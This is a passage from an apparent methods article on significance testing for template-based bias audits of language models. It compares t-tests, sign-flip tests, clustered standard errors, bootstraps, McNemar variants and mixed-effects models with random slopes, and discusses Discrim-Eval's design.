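Using Qiu's ICC of 0.74 for a bias test would be a bigger mistake. That figure is for accuracy, and it is high because variants of one mathematics template are about equally hard for the model. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests advice on industrial maintenance with questions generated from rules, reports an even higher ICC for accuracy, about 0.9. Pairing cancels this shared difficulty because it affects both sentences in a pair. In the seven-template example, an ICC of 0.74 would reduce the effective number of pairs from 1,540 to about nine, but there is no reason to expect group gaps to cluster as strongly as accuracy does.

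ICCs of differences are a better guide, and they vary widely even within one benchmark. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. For models next to each other in the ranking, the ICC of the difference in correctness was practically zero for some pairs and 0.036 for the fourth and fifth models. Because each subject has about 859 questions, even an ICC of 0.036 produces a design effect of 31.5. Telling those two models apart then takes 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains, instead of 432. A tester therefore has to estimate the ICC from the specific gap being measured, and can't dismiss a small ICC if each template has hundreds of pairs.

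Temkit (2026) makes such a correction to the data in *AMEL*. Twelve language models gave yes-or-no verdicts on 63 items (pieces of code, forum comments and meals), either in a fresh conversation or after a series of earlier verdicts. Each of the 8,387 scores is a shift from the fresh-conversation verdict on the same item, which removes the item's overall level, just as comparing the two sentences in a counterfactual pair removes the template's. Temkit writes that treating the scores as independent still overstates the study's power. With an ICC of 0.066 and about 133 scores per item, they carry about as much information as 870 independent scores.

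The main result, a small shift towards "no", still holds when Temkit resamples whole items. The result for forum comments is less certain. The ordinary test gives a p-value below one in ten million, but resampling the 21 items gives an interval from −0.23 to +0.01 standard deviations, which includes zero.

An effective sample size of 870 is still too high for a claim about language models in general, because the twelve models are then a sample too. Their ICC is only 0.026, but each model contributes about 700 scores, so the same formula gives a design effect of about 19. That leaves about 440 effective scores before accounting for clustering by item.

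For social bias, the closest measurement comes from *BiAxisBias*, which records how often eight models endorse stereotypes. Gan and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 existing answers per model and compared each sample's endorsement rate with the average over all 360 templates that had a usable answer. When all 200 answers came from one template, the estimate was off by 10.63 percentage points on average and put two models in the wrong order 20.6% of the time. When the answers were drawn at random across the templates, the error fell to 1.86 points and wrong orderings to 4.8%. The contrast would probably be smaller for a gap between groups measured on reworded templates, because the *BiAxisBias* templates differ in task and in the model's role as well as in wording, and because an endorsement rate includes each template's overall level, which a gap subtracts out.

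## Choosing a significance test when templates are few

In the seven-template example, a t-test on all 1,540 sentence pairs gives t = 7.4, while a t-test on the seven template-level gaps gives t = 1.35. Several other tests are available, and the results of those that treat the templates as a sample also suggest that the average gap could well be zero. The tests differ in what they assume about the templates and in how many templates they need.

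### A t-test on all the sentence pairs

A paired t-test assumes that the differences are independent and that their mean follows a roughly normal distribution. With 1,540 pairs, normality is not a worry, but pairs from the same template are not independent.

In the example, this makes the true standard error about 5.4 times the one the t-test uses. If a system had no average gap over templates of this kind, but its gaps varied between templates as much as in the example, the t-test on pairs would find a significant gap about 72% of the time instead of 5%. Adding fillers would raise that rate. The test is roughly right only for a claim about these seven templates with other fillers.

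### A t-test on the template-level gaps

The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each template and run the t-test on the seven averages, which gives p = 0.23. Medical statisticians do much the same when a trial assigns whole clinics to a treatment. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* reports that Cornfield described two penalties for this design in 1978. One is the design effect. The other, less well known, is that a handful of clusters gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the result has to pass a stricter threshold. Below about 40 independent observations, the usual cut-off of 1.96 is too lenient. The t value has to exceed 2.45 with seven templates, 2.78 with five and 4.30 with three. With the spread in the example, the average gap would have to reach 0.018 to be significant.

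The test assumes that the template-level gaps are independent and roughly normal. Adding fillers doesn't make the differences between templates more normal. Seven values are too few to check normality, and the gap of 0.045 is far from the rest.

Averaging by template can also change the quantity being tested. It gives every template the same weight, whereas an average over all pairs gives more weight to templates with more pairs. This makes no difference in the example, but in the full Equity Evaluation Corpus, the seven emotional templates supply 97% of the gender pairs. The four neutral templates therefore hardly affect the average over pairs, but they would have more than a third of the weight in an average over templates. The tester should choose between the two averages before seeing the results.

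Economists use the same approach for data from a few regions or schools. They estimate the effect separately in each one and run a t-test on the estimates. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, note that separate estimates are often impossible because some clusters contain only treated or only untreated people. Counterfactual pairs don't have this problem, since every template contains both groups.

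### The exact sign-flip test

A sign-flip test does without the normal distribution. If the average gap is zero and gaps are equally likely to fall on either side of it, each template-level gap could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, set out the procedure for clustered data. For templates with equal numbers of pairs, it comes down to four steps:

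1. Calculate the gap in each template and the mean of these gaps.
2. List every possible combination of plus and minus signs for the gaps. Seven templates have 2⁷ = 128 combinations.
3. Calculate the mean for each combination, keeping the sizes of the gaps the same.
4. Count the combinations whose mean is at least as far from zero as the real one. Their share is the p-value.

In the example, 36 of the 128 combinations have a mean of at least 0.010 in either direction, so p = 36/128 = 0.28.

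The observed combination of signs always counts toward the two-sided p-value, and so does the combination with every sign reversed. With T templates, the p-value therefore can't be smaller than 2/2^T.

| Templates | Sign combinations | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.016 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 0.001 |

Five templates cannot produce a p-value below 0.05, even if all five gaps are large and favour the same group. Six can, but only if all the gaps have the same sign. A single exception, however small, raises the p-value to at least 4/64 = 0.063. With seven templates, the p-value can still fall below 0.05 with one exception, provided it is one of the two smallest gaps. A one-sided test halves the minimum p-value, so five templates could reach 0.031, but the tester must have chosen the direction in advance. Stricter thresholds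 need more templates. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's threshold of about 0.0001 would require at least 15, and they used eleven.

The test also gives a confidence interval. The tester subtracts a candidate value from every gap, repeats the test, and keeps the value if the test does not reject it. In the example, the 95% interval runs from −0.0075 to 0.030, close to the t-test's interval of −0.008 to 0.028.

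*Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) points out that, with a small, fixed number of clusters, the method needs errors that are symmetric around zero. Templates may not meet this condition. Suppose nine in ten templates of some kind lean slightly towards men and the tenth leans so strongly towards women that the average gap is zero. More than half of all random samples of six templates would contain only the common type. All six gaps would then favour men, and the test would report a significant average gap that does not exist. A t-test could make the same error.

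The test is easy to run on the wrong unit. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library of the same name for comparing two language models on the same questions. The library runs an exact sign-flip test for up to 12 items and samples sign combinations at random for more. It can also compare two groups on the same templates if the tester enters one average per group for each template. If the tester enters all 1,540 pairs instead, the software flips the sign of each pair's difference separately. This again treats the pairs as independent and would produce a tiny p-value.

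### Clustered standard errors

A *clustered standard error* keeps all the pairs in the calculation but allows those from the same template to be correlated. Miller gives a formula for the difference between two models on questions that come in groups. Applied to the difference between two social groups, with n pairs in total, it is

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ over templates of S²)

where S is the sum, within one template, of each pair's difference minus the overall mean difference. If the pairs in a template are unrelated, positive and negative deviations largely cancel and S stays small. If they all lean the same way, the deviations add up. In the example, the template with a gap of 0.045 is 0.035 above the mean, so its S is 220 × 0.035 = 7.7.

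Miller found that the correction for clustering can be large for ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error of a model's score was about three times the unclustered one. But most template tests have far fewer clusters than DROP's 588 passages.

With few clusters, the formula underestimates the uncertainty, giving 0.0069 instead of 0.0074 in the example. Using the normal distribution, as is usual, lowers the p-value further, to 0.14, compared with 0.23 from the t-test on template-level gaps. Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, prove that the relative bias in the estimated variance shrinks in proportion to the number of clusters. They also stress that removing this bias isn't enough, because the test statistic doesn't follow the standard distribution when clusters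 are few.

No number of clusters guarantees a reliable test. MacKinnon and colleagues write that clustered standard errors can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases, yet unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. Reliability depends mostly on how much the clusters differ from each other, especially in size. In one simulation they describe, one of 201 clusters contained half of the data, and the false positive rate approached 50%. A template test runs this risk if one template accepts far more fillers than the others.

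### Small-sample corrections

The *CR2* correction adjusts for the overall mean lying too close to the data it was calculated from. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2016) combines it with a t-distribution whose cut-off depends on the design. For instance, if one template dominates, the cut-off is stricter than one based only on the number of templates.

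With seven templates of equal size, CR2 multiplies the variance by 7/6. The standard error becomes 0.0074 with a cut-off of 2.45, the same as in the t-test on template-level gaps. The correction is therefore more useful when templates differ in size or when the regression includes other variables, such as sentence length. Pustejovsky and Tipton advise anyone unsure whether a correction is needed to calculate the correction.

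MacKinnon and colleagues recommend almost always running a *wild cluster bootstrap*. Like other bootstraps, it creates many artificial data sets to estimate how much a result varies by chance. To create each one when testing for a zero gap, the tester picks +1 or −1 at random for each template and multiplies all of that template's differences by it. The tester then recalculates the t-statistic with a clustered standard error. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a t-statistic at least as large as the one from the real data.

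For seven equal templates, this is the sign-flip test in another form, and going through all 128 combinations again gives p = 0.28. That value counts 36 combinations, 12 of which tie with the real result. MacKinnon and colleagues' formula counts only results strictly larger than the real one, which would give p = 0.19. With so few combinations, a tester has to say how the software treats ties.

With seven templates, using multipliers with six possible values instead of two raises the number of combinations from 128 to 279,936. Pesaran and Xie cite work by Webb showing that this can improve the test when there are twelve clusters or fewer. The larger number of combinations makes the p-value less coarse, but the data still contain only seven templates. Qiu makes the same point about CR2 and the wild bootstrap, which both rely on the clusters in the sample.

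When there are more clusters and the effect is strong, the correction may have little effect on the conclusion. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) groups its results by 22 tasks. A wild cluster bootstrap raised the p-value for its main result from 0.0002 to 0.0018, still far below 0.05.

### Resampling whole templates

Another kind of bootstrap resamples the templates instead of changing signs. The tester draws seven templates at random from the seven, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn template keeps all its pairs. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the average gaps forms the interval.

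In the example, this interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.024. It is about a quarter narrower than the t-test's interval because the method doesn't adjust for the small number of templates. Qiu found 85% coverage with ten templates, so the difference matters in practice.

With even fewer templates, a large number of resampling draws gives a false impression of precision. Drawing three times with replacement from three templates can produce only ten different mixtures, and one draw in nine consists of the same template three times. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how a language model's behaviour changes during training, had three template groups in one setting and four in another. It used ten thousand draws but warned that the intervals are based on very few groups, and it also reported intervals from resampling items.

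A significance test must resample the templates as well as the sentences. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) shows why with AI agents that operate a computer, where the data have three levels: scenarios, configurations of each scenario, and repeated attempts. Resampling only the attempts gave nominal 95% intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding the scenarios raised it to 95%.

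A tester can also resample the pairs within each drawn template. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) compared the two methods on simulated texts from 20 people, with about 30 texts each. Both methods included a few artificial observations to stabilise the results. Resampling only the people gave 91.7% coverage, while resampling people and then their texts gave 94.7%. But the two-stage method was too conservative when each person contributed only a few texts.

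### Leaving out one template at a time

To check whether a single template is responsible for the result, which none of these tests shows, the tester can drop each template in turn and recalculate the average gap. In the example, dropping the template with the largest gap cuts the average from 0.010 to about 0.004. Dropping the one with a gap of −0.015 raises the average to 0.014, and dropping any one of the other five gives an average between 0.008 and 0.013.

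The tester should not delete a template because it causes a large change in the result, since its gap may be a real finding about a particular kind of sentence. The tester should read the template, print it in the report, and give the result both with and without it.

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) applies this check to models that process images, treating each combination of an occupation and a source photo as a template. It records the largest change in the estimate and whether the effect keeps the same direction. The directions were largely stable. A stable direction is a much weaker result than significance, because the direction changes only if the average of the remaining templates has the opposite sign. In the seven-template example, all seven averages are positive even though zero is well inside the confidence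 interval.

### Yes/no outputs

Some models give a decision instead of a score, such as whether to invite an applicant to an interview. For such outputs, the usual test for pairs is *McNemar's test*. It ignores pairs in which both versions get the same answer and looks only at the *discordant pairs*, in which the answers differ. If b pairs get a "yes" only for the woman and c pairs only for the man, the test statistic is

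χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Without a group gap, b and c should be about equal. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level.

Suppose a tester fills eight templates with 50 pairs each. Of the 400 pairs, 340 get the same answer for the woman and the man, 40 favour the woman and 20 favour the man. The gap is 20/400, or 5 percentage points, and χ² is (40 − 20)²/(40 + 20) = 6.7, which gives p = 0.01.

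But McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose that one template favours the woman 24 times and the man twice, a net difference of 22, while the net differences in the other seven are 2, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. Nearly all the evidence then comes from a single template. An adjusted version by Durkalski and colleagues uses these net differences. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used it to compare patients' answers with those of their relatives, since each patient and relative answered several questions. When all templates have the same number of pairs, the formula is

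χ² = (sum of the net differences)² / (sum of their squares)

In the example, the adjusted statistic is 20²/504 = 0.8, and p rises from 0.01 to 0.37. With so few templates, even this p-value is approximate, and an exact sign-flip test on the eight net differences gives 0.73. The adjusted statistic can't exceed the number of templates, so with three templates it can't reach 3.84.

McNemar's test remains suitable if every pair comes from a different template. Software often switches to an exact version when there are few discordant pairs, as evalci does when there are fewer than 25. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found this version too cautious, with a false positive rate barely above 3% even for 100 pairs. A variant called *mid-p*, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, came closer to the intended 5%.

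### Intervals for a single rate

A tester may want to estimate how often a model gives one kind of answer, such as the stereotyped completion. The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model chooses the stereotype in none of 20 sentences, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly. The *Wilson interval*, which contains the true rates compatible with the observed one, runs from 0 to 16%.

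Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often intervals based on the normal distribution are wrong. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies using that distribution for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions). Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. In small samples, ordinary bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate too rarely, while Wilson intervals did well.

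Bowyer and colleagues then simulated questions that come in groups, with a different success rate for each group. In small samples, both the simple normal interval and the one with clustered standard errors had lower coverage than intended. Wilson intervals are also unsuitable here because they assume independent answers. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian *beta-binomial* model had the right coverage at all sample sizes. With templates, this model gives each template its own rate of "yes" answers and assumes that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. It estimates the average rate and the spread between templates together.

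The comparison favours the Bayesian model, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model they used to analyse it. When they changed the simulated success rates in further tests, the Bayesian model's coverage generally remained at least as good as that of the normal intervals. The grouping was also strong, with an ICC of 0.5 at the average setting, compared with 0.13 in the seven-template example. The simulation is therefore good evidence against relying on clustered standard errors in small samples, but it does not show how large the error would be in a typical bias test.

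Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian interval for such data. Anglin has since tested one that adapts the Wilson interval in two steps. The tester replaces the number of answers with the effective sample size, then reduces that to allow for the small number of clusters. Suppose a model chooses the stereotype in 60% of 1,540 answers from seven templates, and the effective sample size is 52. The second step multiplies 52 by (1.96/2.45)², which leaves about 33. The ordinary Wilson interval runs from 58% to 62%, but the adjusted one runs from 43% to 75%. The adjusted interval includes 50%, so the model may not prefer the stereotype at all. In Anglin's simulations, coverage was close to 95% with both steps. The method's main weakness is that the tester has to estimate the ICC from the same few templates.

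An ordinary Wilson interval can still describe the results on a fixed list. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* tests five language models on 100 orthodontic questions. It presents its Wilson intervals as purely descriptive and compares models using discordant pairs.

### Matching the test to the data

The table applies to tests that use many fillers per template, unless noted otherwise. The boundaries between few and many templates are rough. A mixed-effects model is an alternative for either type of output, particularly if the names are also a sample.

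| Output | Templates | What the claim covers | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, always the same for the same input | Any number | These exact sentences | No test; report the gap and its spread | Gives no information about other sentences |
| Score | Any number | These templates with other fillers | Paired t-test on all pairs | Ignores that the same fillers recur in every template |
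| Score | 2 to 5 | Other templates of this kind | t-test on template-level gaps, with every gap listed | Detects only large, consistent gaps; depends on normality |
| Score | 6 to about 40 | Other templates of this kind | t-test on template-level gaps, checked with a sign-flip test | Skewed gaps can mislead both tests |
| Score, with unequal templates or extra variables | About 10 to 40 | Other templates of this kind | CR2 or wild cluster bootstrap | Unreliable if one template dominates |
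| Score | More than about 40 | Other templates of this kind | Clustered standard errors or resampling of whole templates | Can still fail if templates differ greatly in size |
| Yes/no, in pairs | Many, with one pair each | Other templates of this kind | McNemar's test (mid-p) | Cannot separate the effect of a template from that of its filler |
| Yes/no, in pairs | 6 to about 40 | Other templates of this kind | Sign-flip test on the difference in rates within each template | Coarse p-values; needs symmetric gaps |
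| Yes/no, in pairs | More than about 40 | Other templates of this kind | Durkalski's version of McNemar's test | One extreme template can hide a consistent gap in the others |
| Yes/no, single rate | Many, with one sentence each | Other templates of this kind | Wilson interval | Too narrow if sentences are related |
| Yes/no, single rate | Few | Other templates of this kind | Beta-binomial model or adjusted Wilson interval | Few templates give a poor estimate of the spread between them |

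## Modelling templates, names and groups together

A t-test on template-level gaps reduces each template to one number, which is enough for a single comparison between two groups if the claim covers only the names tested. Many audits are more complicated because several names represent each group, every name appears in every template, and the tester may compare five groups or run several language models on the same sentences.

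If a system reacts oddly to one name, such as Ebony, the error recurs in every template. The t-test's standard error depends only on how much the gaps differ between templates, so it does not account for this error.

A *mixed-effects model* is a regression that estimates average group effects while letting them vary across templates, names or other sampled items. For two groups, it can be written as

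score = β₀ + β₁ × group + a + b × group + c + e

where "group" is 1 for one group and 0 for the other.

- β₀ is the average score for the group coded 0.
- β₁ is the average group gap, which the tester wants to know.
- a is the template's *random intercept*. It raises or lowers the scores of both groups in that template.
- b is the template's *random slope* for group. It is the difference between the gap in that template and the average gap, so it represents the template-by-group interaction.
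- c is the name's random intercept, which is the same in every template.
- e is whatever remains.

The β terms are fixed effects. The software treats a, b and c as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero, and estimates the variance of each distribution. A name has no slope for group because it belongs to only one group.

If there are T templates and K names per group, and every name appears once in every template, then

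variance of the estimated gap = V(b)/T + 2V(c)/K + 2V(e)/(TK)

The intercept a cancels, as it did with counterfactual pairs. Adding templates shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one. In the seven-template example, V(b) was 0.000372. Suppose names also differ with a standard deviation of 0.02, and ignore e.

| Templates | Names per group | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0.0146 |
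| 70 | 5 | 0.0129 |
| 7 | 20 | 0.0096 |
| 70 | 50 | 0.0046 |

With five names per group, using ten times as many templates barely reduces the standard error. For the first design, the t-test on template-level gaps would give a standard error of about 0.0074, half the correct value.

With more than two groups, each group except the baseline gets its own β and random slope. With several language models, the tester can add an effect for each model and let the group gap differ between models. Three or five models are too few to estimate how much models vary in general, so it is usually better to treat them as fixed effects and limit the claim to the models tested.

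### Why the random slope matters

Many analyses include a random intercept for templates but no random slope. The intercept only accounts for differences in overall level between templates, which cancel out of the gap. The phrase "random effects for templates" can therefore describe a model that does not account for the clustering that affects the gap.

Without the slope, the regression treats b as part of e and divides the variance of b by the number of sentences instead of the number of templates. This is the same mistake as running a t-test on all 1,540 pairs. In the seven-template example, the standard error would be close to 0.00135 instead of 0.0074.

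*Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* reports how often leaving out random slopes produces false positives in a simulated experiment with three two-level factors. A regression with only random intercepts falsely detected a three-way interaction 6.9%, 12.4% and 19.7% of the time with 4, 8 and 16 repetitions. With all the random slopes, the rate stayed between 4.6% and 6.2%. Leaving out only the slope that mattered for this test produced up to 24.1% false positives. Once the false positive rates were equalised, all the versions had similar power, so including the slopes reduced power very little.

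Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, used a regression of this kind to test how strongly fill-in-the-blank language models linked personality words to men or women. They criticised earlier work for treating all templates as equal, and added random intercepts for their six templates and for the personality words. But the regression has no random slope for gender, and their results suggest it needs one. For words about empathy, BERT-large had a gap of 2.49 in favour of men in templates without the word "personality", and 0.07 in templates with it. The combined estimate was 0.99.

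That average is uncertain. As a rough calculation, if the two templates without "personality" each had a gap of 2.49 and the other four each had 0.07, a t-test on the six gaps would give p = 0.15. Variation within each type would weaken the evidence further. The difference between templates with and without "personality" is probably a more useful finding than the average.

### Discrim-Eval

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, did include the random slopes. Their test, known as Discrim-Eval, asks a language model to make decisions about people, such as whether a firm should hire an accountant with excellent credentials but little experience. They built it in four steps:

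1. They had a language model list 96 kinds of decision, from granting a visa to approving a refund.
2. The language model wrote a paragraph-long template for each, with blanks for age, race and gender. Each template ended in a question to which "yes" was the better answer for the person.
3. They read all 96 and removed 26, for example because the template concerned a child or because "yes" was not clearly a good outcome. This left 70.
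4. They filled each template with every combination of nine ages (20 to 100), three genders and five racial groups. That makes 135 versions of each template and 9,450 prompts.

A language model also filled in the blanks and smoothed the grammar, so two versions of a prompt could differ in more than the demographic words. A second set of prompts used names and pronouns instead of stating race and gender explicitly.

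Tamkin and colleagues recorded the probability p that the tested model would answer "yes" rather than "no", and converted it to *log-odds*, log(p/(1 − p)). This avoids a ceiling effect. If the baseline applicant's probability of a "yes" is already 95%, another applicant's can be at most 5 percentage points higher, but log-odds have no upper limit. An increase of 1 in the log-odds would, for example, raise a probability of 50% to 73%.

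The regression's fixed effects were age, gender and race, with a white 60-year-old man as the baseline. Its random effects were an intercept for each decision question and random slopes for the interactions between question and each demographic variable. The slopes let the gaps differ between questions, so the uncertainty in the average gaps includes that variation.

They tested Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. Without special instructions, it was more likely to say "yes" for women, non-binary people and people in the four non-white groups than for the baseline, and less likely for older people. These gaps mostly went in the same direction across questions. When names replaced explicit labels, the race gaps were much smaller, and the gap for Black applicants was no longer significant. Telling the model that it could not legally consider protected characteristics removed most of the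 differences.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models newer than Claude 2.0 job applications, credit files and emergency-room cases that differed only in the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Their test materials differ too much from Discrim-Eval to show that models have improved, but Claude 2.0's gaps are no guide to the gaps in current models.

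### Why simple differences gave the same answer

Tamkin and colleagues also estimated the gaps without a mixed-effects model. Within each template, they subtracted the baseline's average log-odds from each group's average, then averaged the differences over templates and calculated the standard error of that mean. The estimates and error bars were very similar to those from the mixed-effects model.

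This is expected with a complete, balanced design. Every template in the explicit version has 27 profiles of Black applicants and 27 of white applicants, with the same ages and genders, so the template's intercept and the average effects of age and gender cancel when the two groups are compared. The difference for each template is then the average gap plus that template's b and a little noise. Every template has the same number of profiles, so a simple average gives each the right weight. The spread of the 70 differences includes both b and the noise, and dividing it by √70 gives essentially the standard error that the regression calculates from separate variance estimates.

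The two methods can disagree when the design is incomplete. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study, which used reworded instructions, the applications shown with Black names were not the same as those shown with white names. The gap in raw averages was −0.32 rating points, but it shrank to −0.01 when they compared ratings of the same applications. A regression with a term for each application can correct this imbalance, but only if enough applications appear with names from both groups.

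### Near-duplicate templates

Both of Tamkin and colleagues' methods count 70 separate templates, but their list of decisions has only 60 different descriptions. Loan approval appears three times, and eight other decisions, including job offers, mortgages and scholarships, appear twice. If the model treats all loan questions alike, the three loan templates don't provide three independent pieces of evidence.

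Even in the worst case, where templates with the same description have identical gaps, the 70 templates would carry about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the correct standard error would be only about 15% larger. A tester can allow for this by adding a random intercept and slope for the scenario, with templates nested inside scenarios. Counting ten reworded versions of a single loan question as ten templates would be far more misleading.

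A scenario term can't account for features that all the templates share. One language model wrote every template from similar instructions, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the range of applications they considered.

### Five names for a group

Names need the same care as templates. For the second version of Discrim-Eval, Tamkin and colleagues had a language model suggest ten first names for each combination of race and gender, and combined them with common surnames. The random effects they describe don't include names, so the error bars don't fully account for the choice of names. Human raters identified the intended race for all the white and Asian names they saw, but only 58% of the Black names. Tamkin and colleagues note that this may partly explain the smaller gap for Black applicants.

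*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows that a result's statistical significance can depend on whether calls or names are treated as independent. Language models decided how much to invest in a start-up whose founder had one of 36 names, three for each combination of gender and six origins. Each run had 5,400 calls, so each name appeared 150 times. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 favoured French names over White American ones by 0.30 standard deviations, and a year later it did not favour them. This change has p < 0.001, after correction for multiple testing, if the calls are treated as independent, but p = 0.13 if the names are the independent units.

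Dropping a single name reversed the direction of at least one origin gap in 13 of 16 runs. All the gaps that reversed were small, at 0.10 standard deviations or less, so a large gap may well keep its direction if a name is dropped. The effect of attending an elite university was easier to measure because every name appeared with both elite and non-elite universities, which cancelled out differences between names.

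Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each combination of race and gender. Their regression has random intercepts for names and for the 12 applications in each field, and they checked the results by leaving out each name and application in turn. But they describe no random group slopes for applications. Adding them would probably widen the intervals, which could weaken a claim that a gap is small, though it would not make a nonsignificant gap significant. They conclude that the rating advantage for Black names is below 0.090 points, the size of a gap in an earlier study, because their upper bound is 0.084. A standard error about 15% larger would push the bound past 0.090.

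A random intercept for names only accounts for differences that vary randomly within a group. If all the names for one group share some other feature, the regression attributes that feature's effect to the group. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) uses 60 names, and those that the tokenizer splits into several pieces are mostly Asian, Black and Hispanic, so a race gap could partly reflect the splitting. Adding more names with the same pattern would only make the estimate of the combined effect more precise. To separate the two effects, the tester has to choose names that match across groups on the other feature, or at least overlap enough on it. In AgentFairBench, Morla and colleagues similarly use the same surnames for men and women of each race, so that surname effects are not confused with gender effects.

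### Few templates and singular fits

A mixed-effects model still needs enough templates. With seven, its estimate of V(b) is as uncertain as the spread of seven template-level gaps. The Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger corrections allow for this uncertainty by replacing the normal distribution with a t-distribution, and in a balanced design they are equivalent to the t-test on template-level gaps.

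With few templates, the software may also report a *singular fit*, which often means that it estimates a variance to be exactly zero. The gap may still vary between templates. For example, if there are four templates and true differences between their gaps contribute as much variance to the measured gaps as noise does, the estimate of V(b) will be zero in about a third of tests. The regression then behaves as if it had no random slope, and the standard error is about 30% too small.

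When a regression with random slopes fails to converge, researchers often remove the slopes. *The pleasure of effort*, a psychology study, kept only the random intercepts because its regressions with random slopes often failed to converge or gave singular fits. The researchers then tested the simpler regression on 5,000 artificial data sets, in which they replaced the outcome with random numbers from a normal distribution, and found false positive rates of 5.2% to 5.5%. The effect does not vary between participants in such data, so the test could not detect the extra false positives that a missing slope causes. For a template test, the artificial data should have an average gap of zero but gaps that differ between templates.

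*How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* points out that unnecessary slopes can reduce power, and that the number of quantities to estimate grows with the square of the number of random effects. With an intercept and seven demographic slopes per question, as in Discrim-Eval, a full regression would estimate eight variances and 28 correlations. The tester can usually drop the correlations first, and then the slopes for variables that are not being tested, but should keep the slope for the group gap. If the regression still fails, the tester can return to the template-level gaps and report separately how much the result depends on individual names.

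### A prior on the variation between templates

A Bayesian mixed-effects model averages over plausible values of V(b) instead of relying on a single estimate. The tester specifies a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data, and the software combines it with the data. Even if zero is the best single estimate, larger values that remain plausible still widen the interval for the gap.

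A *half-normal* prior is a common choice for the standard deviation of gaps between templates. With a scale of 0.02, it puts about two thirds of the probability below 0.02 and 95% below 0.04. In the seven-template example, if the names are fixed and all average gaps are equally plausible beforehand, this prior gives a 95% interval for the average gap of about −0.007 to 0.027, close to the t-test's interval of −0.008 to 0.028.

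With so few templates, the choice of prior matters. A scale of 0.005, which assumes that gaps hardly vary between templates, shrinks the interval to roughly 0.000 to 0.020, so that zero is barely inside it. A critic could reasonably attribute much of that precision to the prior. The tester should base the scale on earlier tests of the same kind if possible, fix it before seeing the results, show how a wider scale changes the interval, and set a separate prior for names.

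### What NIST recommends

For yes/no answers, the usual choice is a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM). It has the same fixed and random effects but uses them to predict the log-odds of a "yes". Tamkin and colleagues did not need one for Discrim-Eval because they could read the probabilities directly.

Keller and colleagues, in the NIST report AI 800-3, applied GLMMs to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. For accuracy on a broader population of questions, GLMMs gave similar estimates to simple averages but narrower intervals. NIST cautions that this depends on a well-specified model, and that GLMMs require more assumptions, although evaluators can check some of them. NIST's summary, *New Report*, calls the method "one promising approach" rather than a requirement, and states that no single formula suits every evaluation. It more firmly recommends that evaluators say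 which statistical model they use and disclose its assumptions.

A GLMM can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table tasks, their answers to the same question were more consistent than on the fallacy tasks, but their performance varied more between questions. In a bias test, a tester could use the same method to find out whether new templates or repeated runs would help more.

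NIST's examples concern accuracy, where a random intercept per question is enough because the variation that matters is in how hard the questions are. A tester who copies such a model and adds only a term for group would leave out the random slope, and the group gap would again look too certain.

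## Planning the number of templates and correcting for many comparisons

With any of these methods, the number of templates limits how small a gap the test can detect. Testers therefore have to choose that number in advance, and they need more templates if they make many comparisons.

### The WinoBias calculation

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated how many examples a bias test needs and concluded that the test sets then in use could confirm only the most extreme biases. The paper uses the example of a hypothetical system for coreference resolution (deciding whom a pronoun refers to) that is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes, such as those with a male doctor, than on sentences that don't.

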